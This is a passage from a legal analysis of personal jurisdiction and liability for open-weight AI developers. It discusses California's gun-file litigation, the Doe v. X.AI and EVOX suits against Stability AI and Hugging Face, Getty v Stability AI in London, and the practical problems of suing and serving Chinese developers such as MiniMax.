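Some of the old limit survives, because Gorsuch distinguished laws that directly regulate deals with no connection to the state. His example was the Illinois takeover statute in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which could have blocked an offer even if no shareholder lived in Illinois. The Florida plaintiffs want California's law to be treated as a law of this kind. In the amended complaint they say that it is "not a mere product-entry rule", because they ship no guns to California, and that it forces them to censor or restructure a website that serves the whole country.

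This is a hard argument to win. California's distribution statute covers only files that go to a person in the state, so it looks much like a rule about what may enter the state. The plaintiffs concede that California may regulate distribution "occurring in California", so the outcome depends largely on where a download happens. In *Gutnick*, the High Court of Australia placed it where the reader was. The plaintiffs would place it in Florida, where they publish. They add that visitors can hide their location, but Defense Distributed's screening of New Jersey visitors suggests that a publisher can keep out many visitors from a particular state.

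Their objection to the remedy is stronger. They say California officials have told the court they may need to enforce an order through internet providers and social media platforms. If a provider took the files down, people in Florida would lose them too, including the licensed manufacturer, who may lawfully use them. An order requiring the defendants to block visitors from California would be much less problematic.

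The neighbour's suit would hardly raise this problem. He wants compensation for an injury in Tennessee, and under *Allstate v. Hague* (1981) a state may apply its own law if it has significant contacts with the dispute that give it a real interest. An injury to a resident at home plainly qualifies. The company would have a better objection if a jury added punitive damages to make it stop releasing weights anywhere. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which concerned a car BMW had repainted without telling the buyer, the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW to change its lawful conduct in other states. The company could raise the same objection to an order to delete the model from Hugging Face for everyone, because Oregon allows the release and Oregonians use the model.

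### Which contacts an open-weight developer would share

| California's allegation | Nearest equivalent in an open-weight release | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Free files that Californians can download | Weights on a public page | Nearly universal |
| No check on location or licence | A download page without an application form | Very common |
| A design made for Californians | A model trained for one state's laws or customers | Rare |
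| Stickers mocking California's laws | A blog post attacking a state's AI bill | Occasional |
| Terms that mention California | A licence or privacy policy that does | Common |
| Donations from Californians | Donations to a volunteer project, or fees for a company's paid service | Common among companies |

California's allegations about open downloads would also apply to a developer who only posts weights, but *Pavlovich* makes these the least useful to the state. If the San Francisco court found jurisdiction on that basis alone, it would depart from the California Supreme Court, and every developer with a public download page would have reason to worry. Designing files for Californians is much better evidence of targeting the state. A ruling that relied mainly on that evidence would not reach most developers, because they train one model for everybody.

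The allegations in between are harder to judge. Judges disagree about terms that mention a state, as they did over 3Commas's privacy policy. Gatalog's line about consumer complaints is weaker evidence than a licence clause that chooses a state's law and courts. For the Oregon company, standard wording of this kind would probably mention California but not Tennessee.

Criticising a state's law should count for very little. The stickers show that CTRLPew knew what California banned, but people all over the country joke about Californian gun laws, and a Texan may be more likely to buy one than someone in San Francisco. Selling a sticker to a Californian is a real contact with the state, but California is not suing over stickers. To rely on those sales, it would have to argue that the merchandise and the files are one business. California alleges in its complaint that merchandise and donations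 subsidise the free downloads. An AI company that funds open releases with income from hosted access has the same arrangement on a larger scale, so a ruling for California on this ground would matter more to developers than one based on the design for Californians.

AI developers do not yet face a close equivalent of California's distribution statute, which treats the download itself as the violation. Suppose Tennessee passed one for models that people can easily turn to violence, and the Oregon company left its page open. If the state sued over the company's 9,000 Tennessee downloads, its claim would arise directly from them, so the state would not have the neighbour's problem with the German stranger's copy. It would still have to show that the company had aimed at Tennessee, as the judge's dismissal of the Kansas age-verification suits illustrates. But if the statute used California's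 rate of $25,000 a violation and a court counted each download separately, the claim would come to $225 million, and few small developers would risk a default judgment of that size by relying on a jurisdictional defence.

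## Stable Diffusion in the courts of California and England

The California officials who sued Gatalog in their own state's court have to show that publishers in Florida targeted California. Three teenagers in Tennessee blame an open-weight image generator for sexual abuse images that someone made of them. They are suing its developer in California, where the developer has offices, so they don't have to show that it targeted Tennessee.

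Their case, *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*, began on 16 March 2026 in the San Jose division of the federal court for northern California, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). At first it concerned only Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of two law firms representing the plaintiffs, alleged that people had used Grok to make the images from real photographs and that xAI had licensed its generator to other companies' apps.

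On 14 July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Two more plaintiffs, in Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit on the same day, but their claims are about Grok. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the claims against Stability AI come from the three Tennesseans. They now allege that the app on the wrongdoer's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". They will have to prove that, and Stability AI will very likely ask what evidence they have, since they blamed only xAI in March.

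The teenagers are in a similar position to the Tennessee neighbour. Somebody else deliberately harmed the teenagers with another company's tool, which allegedly relied on a model that Stability AI had given away.

### What the plaintiffs allege about the releases

CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* gives the teenagers' account of the design decisions they object to (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Stanford researchers found in 2023 that the web images used to train Stable Diffusion included abuse material. Version 1.0 had a filter that other developers could bypass, and the plaintiffs say the training data made the model easier to exploit. Version 2.0 had stronger protections. Users complained, and the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI then weakened the protections, which led to apps that make explicit images of real people.

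According to Michigan Public, scholars at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that a later model produced a higher proportion of explicit images than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. These findings fit the plaintiffs' claim about the company's motive but do not prove it. Users may have disliked version 2 for reasons unrelated to safety. Stability AI had trained it from scratch on a new dataset, with a different component for processing users' requests, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

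Much of this matters more to liability than to jurisdiction. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI knew its models "would foreseeably be used" in this way, but since *World-Wide Volkswagen*, foreseeing an injury has not by itself given a court jurisdiction over a seller. The design allegations are more useful for establishing jurisdiction, because people make design decisions in particular places. If the staff who loosened the protections after version 2 worked in Los Angeles, the claim arises partly from what the company did in California.

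### Why Tennesseans would sue in California

Jurisdiction probably explains much of the choice of court. xAI had its main office in Palo Alto, which the San Jose court serves, and the complaint in another recent lawsuit lists a Los Angeles address as the main office of Stability AI's American parent company. If both addresses are right, courts in California have general jurisdiction over both companies, and the judge need not consider what either company did towards Tennessee.

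Only a court in a defendant's home state could easily hear a lawsuit this broad. A Tennessee court might have heard the teenagers' claims, but under *Bristol-Myers Squibb* it probably could not have heard the Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs' claims as well. According to Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs also want to represent two nationwide classes, one against each company, each with a Tennessee subclass. The Sixth and Seventh Circuits have held that a court in a class action needs jurisdiction only over the named plaintiffs' claims. The Supreme Court has not settled that question, which does not arise in a defendant's home state.

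*Concord* suggests that the teenagers would have had difficulty establishing personal jurisdiction over Stability AI in Tennessee, since Anthropic had paying customers there and still won a transfer to California. Tennessee's state courts also use the stream-of-commerce-plus test. And if the app sent photographs to a distant server for processing, as such apps often do, there may never have been a copy of Stable Diffusion on a machine in Tennessee. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser did not sue elsewhere simply to avoid travel, since the firm has an office in Nashville.

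One of their claims, under the federal statute known as Masha's Law, might have made a Tennessee suit easier. The law lets people who were sexually exploited as children sue for damages and serve a defendant in any federal district where it lives or may be found. Federal courts have read similar wording in other statutes as allowing them to count a defendant's contacts with the whole country. That would help against Stability AI's American companies, though less obviously against its London one. The neighbour doesn't have this option because the only claim available is negligence under state law.

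The teenagers give up little by suing in California except the chance of a Tennessee jury. A federal court there uses California's rules to decide which state's law governs a state-law claim, and under those rules it may well apply Tennessee's negligence and product liability law. The proposed subclasses suggest that the teenagers' lawyers expect this.

Other victims with good lawyers are likely to make the same choice whenever the developer has a home in the United States. If they do, courts will rarely have to decide whether free downloads give a victim's own state jurisdiction over the developer. The first rulings on that question may come from suits against foreign developers or by plaintiffs who cannot afford to sue far away.

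### Stability AI's objection in Delaware

Stability AI has contested jurisdiction before, in the American half of its litigation with Getty Images, the photograph agency. Getty sued in Delaware in February 2023. The London company, Stability AI Ltd, objected that Delaware had no jurisdiction over it and asked that the case otherwise be moved to northern California. After more than two years of argument and a search for evidence about the company's contacts, the court had not ruled on jurisdiction. In August 2025 Getty dropped the Delaware case and, according to Mondaq, refiled in the federal court for northern California.

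The dispute produced some evidence that later plaintiffs can use. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), brought by a photography company, cites a filing that Stability AI made in Delaware on 29 July 2024. According to EVOX, the London company admitted there that a substantial number of its employees, including senior executives, lived in California. That statement supported Stability AI's request to transfer the Delaware case to California, but it would weaken any argument the company now makes that California courts lack jurisdiction over it.

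In another early case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued in San Francisco in January 2023 over the use of their pictures in training. Judge Orrick's main rulings in 2023 and 2024 dealt with copyright and related claims, not personal jurisdiction. The London company's record suggests that it contests jurisdiction where it has few staff and argues the merits where it has many. The American companies would probably fail if they contested jurisdiction in the teenagers' suit. For the London company, the judge would have to ask which of its decisions about safeguards were made by people in California.

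### Suing the host as well: EVOX

EVOX, a company based in Chino, California, photographs cars and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites. On 2 July 2026 it sued the makers of Stable Diffusion in the federal court in Los Angeles. It also sued Hugging Face, which stores the model's weights, and DeviantArt, an online community for artists that sells an image generator built on the model. EVOX had searched a list of two billion image links that it says the developers used in training, and found links to 103,957 of its photographs.

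EVOX's complaint covers all the defendants in a single paragraph on personal jurisdiction. EVOX alleges that they "regularly conduct and have conducted business in California", including by "licensing and supplying products and services" there, and that the copying took place in the Los Angeles district and harmed EVOX there. It makes all these allegations "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for allegations that they believe but cannot yet prove.

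A single paragraph alleging jurisdiction over six companies would not survive a serious challenge, because *Calder* requires separate contacts for each defendant. Regularly doing business in a state does not create general jurisdiction, and EVOX's own address is not enough after *Walden*. But the complaint's next few paragraphs give facts about each company, which differ considerably.

| Defendant | Incorporated | Main office | Part in the dispute | Route for a California court |
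|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, Inc. | Delaware | Los Angeles | Owns the other two Stability companies | General jurisdiction |
| Stability AI US Services | Delaware | Los Angeles | Employs the group's Californian staff | General jurisdiction |
| Stability AI Ltd | England | London | Released Stable Diffusion | Work by people in California |
| Runway | Delaware | New York | Helped develop the model and released versions of it | San Francisco office, if its staff took part |
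| Hugging Face | Delaware | New York | Stores and serves the files | Downloads and customers in California |
| DeviantArt | Delaware | New York, with a "primary corporate office" in Los Angeles | Sells a service built on the model | General jurisdiction if Los Angeles is the real headquarters, otherwise its subscribers |

The two Los Angeles companies are easy to reach, but the London company probably did more of what EVOX complains about. EVOX therefore alleges that the three are one business with shared funds, officers and staff, but courts seldom ignore the separation between companies on such general allegations. EVOX also names two machine-learning engineers in California who worked on Stable Diffusion models, which gives it a better argument. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, the Supreme Court pointed out that the company had not developed Plavix in California, whereas EVOX can say that the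 defendant developed part of the product there. The same fact would help the Tennessee teenagers, who need it more than EVOX does because they were not harmed in California.

Runway makes AI video and image tools. One of its scientists, Patrick Esser, helped invent the method behind Stable Diffusion, and EVOX quotes him as saying that Runway released the model "openly for everyone to use". Before *Briskin*, Runway might have cited that remark to show that it had not singled out California. That argument is no longer enough by itself in the Ninth Circuit, but EVOX still has to connect Runway with California. Runway's San Francisco office may provide that connection if its staff worked on the model or sold services based on it.

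DeviantArt shows how selling access to somebody else's weights can make a company easy to sue. It charges subscribers for a generator called DreamUp. According to EVOX, DeviantArt's chief technology officer said that the company had not fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, so it had no new weights to share. Californian subscribers would be DeviantArt's own contacts with the state, but not Stability AI's unless Stability AI took a share of the fees or was otherwise involved in the service.

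### Whether the host is easier to reach than the developer

Hugging Face is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in Brooklyn, so Delaware and New York have general jurisdiction over it. To support jurisdiction in California, EVOX says only that Hugging Face lets employees work remotely and that a number of them live in the state. Similar evidence about Anthropic's staff did not establish jurisdiction in *Concord*.

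EVOX has stronger evidence than the staff. Hugging Face also hosts Stanford Cars, a dataset of 8,144 car images. EVOX says that 225 of them are its own photographs and that people have downloaded the dataset at least 90,000 times. For this claim, EVOX does not have to prove anything about how a model learns, since the files are the photographs themselves. If Californians downloaded the dataset, the claim arises directly from deliveries into the state.

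Hugging Face also knows more about those deliveries than most uploaders do, because it compiles location logs that uploaders may never buy. It would therefore have trouble denying that it knew Californians were downloading files, which matters under *Briskin*. On this point a host is more exposed to jurisdiction than the developers who use it, although it can still argue that it earns nothing from a free download and treats every request alike.

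Whether the host is liable is a separate question. Section 230, the federal shield for online services, does not cover intellectual property claims such as copyright. Copyright law has its own protection for hosts, but only for those that have registered an agent to receive complaints. EVOX alleges that Hugging Face first did so on 17 April 2025, after it had distributed Stanford Cars more than 5,000 times. The Tennessee neighbour's claim concerns an assault, so he would immediately face a Section 230 defence if he sued Hugging Face for hosting the German stranger's copy.

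Suing the host as well would not give a court jurisdiction over the developer either. The patients in *Bristol-Myers Squibb* sued both the maker of Plavix and McKesson, a Californian company that distributed it. The Supreme Court said that the maker's contract with a Californian distributor was not enough to give California jurisdiction over the maker. If the neighbour sued in New York, where Hugging Face would be at home, the Oregon company could cite the same passage, so he would still need the argument from *Licci* about the company's own upload.

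A plaintiff who wanted all six of EVOX's defendants in one court with the least dispute over jurisdiction might consider Delaware, where five of them are incorporated. But Getty had already spent two and a half years there trying to keep the sixth, Stability AI Ltd, in its lawsuit.

### Getty in London: the training claim

Getty easily established the English court's jurisdiction over Stability AI Ltd. Because the company is English, Getty could serve it in London without a judge's permission or a jurisdictional gateway, both of which Tulip needed for the bitcoin developers. Territory came into dispute later, under copyright law, because a British copyright covers copying only in the United Kingdom.

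Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI answered that the training had taken place outside Britain, on computers it rented from Amazon. Getty defeated an early attempt to end the claim, which left it free to look for evidence of training in Britain. In June 2025, near the end of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no such evidence and dropped the training claim. It also dropped its claim over infringing images that the model had produced, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them.

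In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), which records rulings of 16 December, the High Court of Justice judge later dismissed the abandoned claims instead of letting Getty withdraw them, because the parties had fought them to the end at vast expense. But she included an explanation of what had happened in the order, so that nobody could later suggest, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had decided them. "Elsewhere" presumably includes California, where Getty is making similar claims.

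In its London defence, Stability AI argued that its training on the works took place in the United States. That is a good answer to a claim under British law, but it weakens any argument that American copyright law does not apply. A developer can't easily avoid training in some country, though it can choose the one whose law it would rather face.

### Whether a download imports an "article"

Getty's one remaining copyright claim did not depend on where the training took place. As the High Court of Justice explains, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful for people to import or distribute an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if someone has imported it into the United Kingdom and making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from making pirated copies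 overseas and shipping them in.

Getty argued that the weights were the article, and that the article entered Britain when people there downloaded them. It also argued that training the weights in Britain would have involved unlawful copying, because the trainers had to store the photographs first.

Stability AI replied that an article must be a physical object, but Smith held that a file in cloud storage can be one. The Act defines copying to include storage "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant things like floppy disks, but courts normally read a statute in the light of later technology. She reasoned that if only physical articles counted, an author would have no protection when someone both made and traded a copy electronically, and she found no reason to think Parliament had wanted that. Some other laws expressly cover intangible things, such as the European Union's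 revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product.

Getty won that point but lost the claim, because Smith held that the weights were not an infringing copy. She reasoned that an infringing copy has to be a copy, at least for a moment. She took this from *Sony v Ball* (2004), which concerned chips that let PlayStation consoles run pirated games. While such a game was running, the console's memory chip held a piece of it for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy during that time. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures, even briefly. The pictures were copied on the computers that did the training, and the weights only changed in response.

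The file sizes help to explain her view. An expert, Professor Brox, estimated that the full set of training images comes to about 220 terabytes, whereas the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, which is too small to contain all the pictures. The weights might still contain a few, and the experts agreed that such models sometimes memorise individual images. But Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of its works.

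The English ruling would not settle a case in which someone showed that a model had stored their picture. A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result in a suit by the German music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, whose model could reproduce song lyrics nearly word for word. EVOX plainly wants to make this kind of argument in Los Angeles. It quotes Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. The quotation helps EVOX, but a chief executive promoting a product is a less reliable source on the file's contents than the experts who examined it for the English court.

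Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success, since it raised a pure question of law that no court had considered before and on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. The appeal cannot revive the training claim, so it will not decide whether training a model in Britain on copyrighted pictures is lawful.

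### Weights that enter the country and services that stay abroad

Smith also recorded what she would have found on the facts, in case the Court of Appeal disagrees with her. These findings matter beyond copyright because she treated releasing weights differently from running a hosted service.

For version 2 and several later models, Stability AI put the weights on Hugging Face under its own name. Smith found that downloads to British computers were imports and that there had been many of them, perhaps millions. She could find this without server logs because a witness agreed to it in cross-examination and Stability AI did not dispute it. A Tennessee court might also get its download figures from the developer's staff under oath.

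Stability AI also offered the model through DreamStudio, a website where users type a request and receive a picture. The model ran on machines outside Britain, and users received no copy of the weights. Getty accepted that this involved no import, and Smith agreed. She added that providing a remote service could never be this kind of infringement, whatever the right answer on downloads. The same applied to a later service that lets other companies' software send requests to Stability AI's machines.

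Stability AI was still subject to some English law, although it hosted the model abroad. Stable Diffusion's pictures sometimes included a garbled version of Getty's watermark, so Getty also sued for trade mark infringement. It won a narrow part of that claim, including over pictures that British users could get from version 1 through the hosted services. Trade mark infringement depends on the sign that reaches the customer, and the pictures reached customers in Britain even though the model did not. Smith refused Stability AI permission to appeal against those findings.

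Another problem with the first release is identifying who published the weights. Academic researchers in Munich posted versions 1.1 to 1.4 on their own group's pages in August 2022. Stability AI had lent them computing power, announced the release and linked to the files. Smith's list of the models that Stability AI was responsible for distributing on Hugging Face did not include version 1. Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. The Tennessee teenagers are suing partly over the first release, but if their wrongdoer's app used an early version, Stability AI could reply that it did not publish the weights. The plaintiffs would have to rely on its help with the training and publicity, or find out whether the app used a later model.

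An American court could not simply adopt these findings, because a British statute on imports and the test for personal jurisdiction depend on different facts. A hosted service usually exposes its developer to jurisdiction more than downloadable weights do, because its accounts and payments are contacts with the users' states even if the model never leaves the developer's machines. Hosting the model abroad would therefore help a developer avoid the English import rule, but giving the weights away and selling nothing in Tennessee would be a better way to stay out of that state's courts.

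The difference also affects the app in the teenagers' case. If its makers downloaded Stable Diffusion to a server in Virginia and sent finished images to a phone in Tennessee, then on Smith's approach the weights went to Virginia and only the images went to Tennessee. If a state law modelled on California's gun-file statute banned distributing such a model to people in the state, it would cover a hobbyist who let Tennesseans download the weights but not the business that used them on Tennesseans' photographs. To reach the app, a legislature would have to regulate the service or the images as well.

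Smith's most useful finding for the Tennessee neighbour is that Stability AI was responsible for distributing its models through Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's computers sent the files and users requested them. A developer in an American court would argue that those downloads were the acts of third parties, which do not count under *Hanson*. The neighbour could cite Smith for the view that a developer who posts weights on a hosting service is distributing them itself. However, the point was easy to decide because Stability AI acknowledged that it had made the weights available there. Smith also avoided the harder question of who had brought them into the UK. An article can be an infringing copy whoever imported it, so she said it did not matter whether a download was the developer's act or the user's, a distinction that would matter a great deal in Tennessee.

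## Developers abroad: nationwide contacts, service and collecting a judgment

Stability AI's London company has American affiliates, and some of its staff work in California. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some of which have no presence in the United States. Suppose the developer in the Tennessee case is one of these, based in Hangzhou with no American office, staff or assets. It uploaded the same model to the same New York hosting service, and 9,000 of the downloads again came from Tennessee.

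The neighbour could always have sued the Oregon company in its home state, but no American state has general jurisdiction over the Hangzhou company. He still has to show availment and relatedness in Tennessee, and the company's location creates several more obstacles.

### Fairness to a foreign defendant

Eight of the nine justices in *Asahi* agreed that it was unfair for California to hear the suit against the Japanese valve maker, though they disagreed about the stream of commerce. The injured motorcyclist had settled, leaving a Taiwanese company's claim against Asahi over valves the company had bought in Taiwan. California had little interest in who won, while Asahi would have had to cross the Pacific and submit to a foreign legal system. Justice O'Connor wrote that courts should take great care before extending jurisdiction to defendants abroad.

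The neighbour's case looks different, because everything in the dispute except the developer is in Tennessee. O'Connor also wrote that once a foreign defendant has minimum contacts with a state, the interests of the plaintiff and the state will often justify even a serious burden on the defendant.

Foreign companies now seldom avoid jurisdiction on this ground alone. Loujain AlHathloul, a Saudi activist, sued the Emirati company DarkMatter and three former American intelligence operatives in Oregon, accusing them of hacking her phone. The federal judge's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) found enough contacts with the United States, partly because the alleged wrong took place while she was in the country. The defendants failed to show that jurisdiction would be unreasonable. As in *3Commas*, a contract could also weaken the Hangzhou company's objection to the burden.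 The company agreed to the jurisdiction of New York's courts when it signed up to Hugging Face, which would count against it more in New York than in Tennessee.

The fairness test might protect a student in Chengdu who uploaded one model and never earned anything from it. The cost of an American lawsuit could ruin the student, and a court would have few contacts to weigh against that hardship. An AI company with hundreds of engineers would find it much harder to claim hardship.

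### Contacts with the whole country

In *Nicastro*, the English maker of the metal-shearing machine escaped New Jersey's courts although Justice Kennedy accepted that it had targeted the United States as a whole. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2) deals with that gap for some lawsuits. Its drafters added it in 1993, after the Supreme Court had pointed out in *Omni Capital v. Rudolf Wolff* (1987) that foreign defendants could violate federal law and still be out of every federal court's reach. As Transnational Litigation Blog sets out, the rule has three conditions:

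- The claim arises under federal law.
- No state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant.
- Exercising jurisdiction is consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes.

If a plaintiff meets these conditions, a federal court can count the defendant's contacts with the whole country instead of one state. Several appeals courts presume that the plaintiff has met the second condition unless the defendant names a state where it could be sued. A defendant that names one gives the plaintiff a place to sue.

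Counting contacts nationwide would help a great deal against the Hangzhou company. If Tennessee's share of American downloads matches its share of the population, about 450,000 of the 500,000 downloads were American. The upload to New York would also count, though it does not connect the company with Tennessee. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), summarised in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Will Co., Ltd. v. Ka Lee* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had found that the operators of a Hong Kong video site had not aimed it at the United States. The court relied partly on the operators' decision to host the site in Utah and pay for faster delivery in North America. The Hangzhou company could answer that it did not pay Hugging Face for any similar service.

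But the neighbour can't use the rule, because his negligence claim arises under Tennessee law. Even if he left his attacker out of the suit so that a federal court could hear it, that court would have jurisdiction over the developer only if a Tennessee state court would.

In *Doe v. WebGroup*, the Ninth Circuit held in a footnote that once Rule 4(k)(2) gives a court jurisdiction over a federal claim, the court can also hear a related state claim against the same defendant. The Tennessee teenagers who are suing Stability AI have a federal claim, under Masha's Law. If a Chinese company had made the model, they could have used Rule 4(k)(2) and added their negligence claim. So a Tennessean's chance of suing a Chinese developer depends on whether Congress has legislated about her kind of injury. Federal law covers copyright owners and victims of child sexual abuse images, but not victims of ordinary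 assault.

### What *Fuld* changed

In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank, and their families, sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in New York under a federal anti-terrorism statute. Appeals courts had thrown out earlier suits of this kind because the attacks had too little connection to the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that treats the two organisations as consenting to jurisdiction if they pay attackers who killed or injured Americans, or the attackers' families, or if they carry on certain activities in the United States.

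All nine justices upheld that law on 20 June 2025. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven of them, reasoned that the minimum-contacts test under the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits the states, exists partly to stop one state from intruding on another. The Fifth Amendment limits the federal government, which doesn't raise that concern and conducts foreign affairs for the whole country. Congress can therefore give federal courts broader personal jurisdiction than a state can give its own courts.

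Roberts did not say how much more. The 2019 law covered two named organisations and conduct closely tied to the United States, in a sensitive area of foreign policy, and he found that it would satisfy even a reasonableness test. A statute that let Americans sue any foreigner whose free model had contributed to an injury would be much broader. It would have a fair chance of being upheld if it covered only injuries in the United States and developers that knowingly offered their models to Americans, but the argument would be new.

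*Fuld* changes nothing for the neighbour yet. The Fourteenth Amendment still limits the jurisdiction of Tennessee's courts, and no federal statute gives him a claim against an AI developer. Federal courts also still look for national contacts when they apply Rule 4(k)(2), as a ruling on a Chinese AI company eleven months after *Fuld* shows.

### Serving papers in China

A court with jurisdiction can't bind a defendant until someone formally delivers the lawsuit to that defendant. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on sending court papers abroad. To serve a Chinese developer, the plaintiff's lawyer would have the complaint translated into Chinese and send it with a standard form to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges for a Chinese court to deliver it. China has objected to the treaty's quicker routes, including the post, and can refuse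 a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security.

Disney and other film studios suing the Chinese AI company MiniMax consulted specialists who expected service in China and Singapore to take 8 to 24 months, according to Levy (2025) in *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

Plaintiffs have tried email instead, because a federal rule lets a judge approve any method of service that no international agreement prohibits. In a case about counterfeit Baby Shark merchandise, a New York judge allowed email, and most of the Chinese sellers never replied. Two appeared and objected that the Hague Service Convention prohibits it, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* reports that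 the Second Circuit agreed with them. Trial judges elsewhere in the country have approved email service to China, and the Second Circuit's decision does not bind a court in Tennessee.

The treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, which could be true of a developer who publishes under a pseudonym. It also does not apply when the plaintiff can complete service inside the United States. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff serve the German car maker by delivering papers to its American subsidiary, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent. The Hangzhou company has no such subsidiary. Hugging Face only stores its files, and an ordinary account does not make the host the uploader's agent for receiving legal papers.

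### A default judgment and a Chinese court

If the Hangzhou company ignores the papers, the neighbour can ask for a default judgment. The treaty lets an American judge enter one without proof of delivery if six months have passed since the request and the plaintiff has made every reasonable effort to get a certificate from the Chinese authorities. But judges usually check that they have jurisdiction before entering a default against a foreigner. In Tennessee, where courts use the stream-of-commerce-plus test, the neighbour could well lose at that point even if the company never appears.

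If the neighbour wins, he has a judgment against a company that owns nothing in the United States. The judgment could still be useful later, since Tennessee judgments last ten years and a plaintiff can ask to renew them. If the company opened an American office, or sold hosted access through an American payment firm, he might be able to collect in the United States. Until then he would have to collect in China.

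China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but a Chinese court can enforce an American one on the basis of reciprocity. For a long time, this required the other country to have enforced a Chinese judgment first. An American court did so in a product case in 2009, when a federal judge in Los Angeles enforced a Chinese judgment against Robinson, an American helicopter maker, over a crash in the Yangtze. In 2017 a court in Wuhan relied on that decision to enforce a California default judgment of about $147,000 over a failed share deal. Chinese courts have since enforced a few more American judgments, mostly in commercial disputes, and in 2022 the Supreme People's Court relaxed the reciprocity test.

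The amended Chinese civil procedure law, in force since January 2024, lists the grounds for refusal. Several of them would matter to the neighbour:

- The American court lacked jurisdiction under its own law, or the dispute had no appropriate connection with the United States.
- Nobody had properly summoned the defendant.
- Enforcement would violate China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

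A Chinese court would probably accept an injury in Tennessee as an appropriate connection, so the neighbour's hardest point would again be American law on jurisdiction. Serving the developer by email is a poor choice even where an American judge allows it, because it saves time at the start but could lead a Chinese court to refuse the judgment for improper summons. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges that they may refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, which would exclude most punitive damages. The public-interest ground for refusal is the least predictable, and a judgment that blamed a leading Chinese AI company for releasing its model would be far more sensitive than one about a share deal.

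He could avoid all of this by suing in Hangzhou, where the courts have jurisdiction over a local company and can order it to pay. China's conflict-of-laws statute normally applies the law of the victim's home to product claims, so a Chinese judge might apply Tennessee law. But he would need Chinese lawyers, translated evidence and a lot of money, and his claim against the attacker would have to stay in Tennessee.

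### The studios against MiniMax

Chinese AI companies sometimes appear in American courts. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in Los Angeles over Hailuo AI, its hosted service for making pictures and short videos. The studios say Hailuo readily produces their characters, including Darth Vader and Spider-Man. They also sued Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, a Shanghai company, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company.

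On 19 December Judge Blumenfeld threatened to dismiss the case because the studios had not served the defendants within 90 days. The studios replied that the deadline does not apply to defendants abroad, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeking service of complaint v. China-based MiniMax via Hague Convention* (2026) shows that they were still trying to serve MiniMax under the Hague Convention in February. In early March the defendants' American lawyers resolved the problem by agreeing to accept service. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026) reports that Kunlun, a Chinese company sued in another case, had still not been served.

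The Shanghai company accepted service, then contested jurisdiction in April (MLex, *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case*, 2026). It argued that MiniMax was only a brand name and that any American contacts belonged to the Singapore company (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

Blumenfeld rejected that argument in May 2026. Copyright is federal law, so he could use Rule 4(k)(2) and count contacts with the whole country. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough at this stage. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the record contains competing evidence", which he had to resolve in the studios' favour for now. The company may therefore raise the objection again once both sides have gathered evidence.

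The ruling is generous to the plaintiffs. In *WebGroup*, the Ninth Circuit was wary of treating trademark registrations as proof of aiming at the United States, and used them only to confirm other evidence. A trademark application deliberately requests the protection of American law, so it fits purposeful availment well. The application is less closely linked to the copying of Darth Vader, though the studios can argue that the company sought the mark to sell the service that does the copying.

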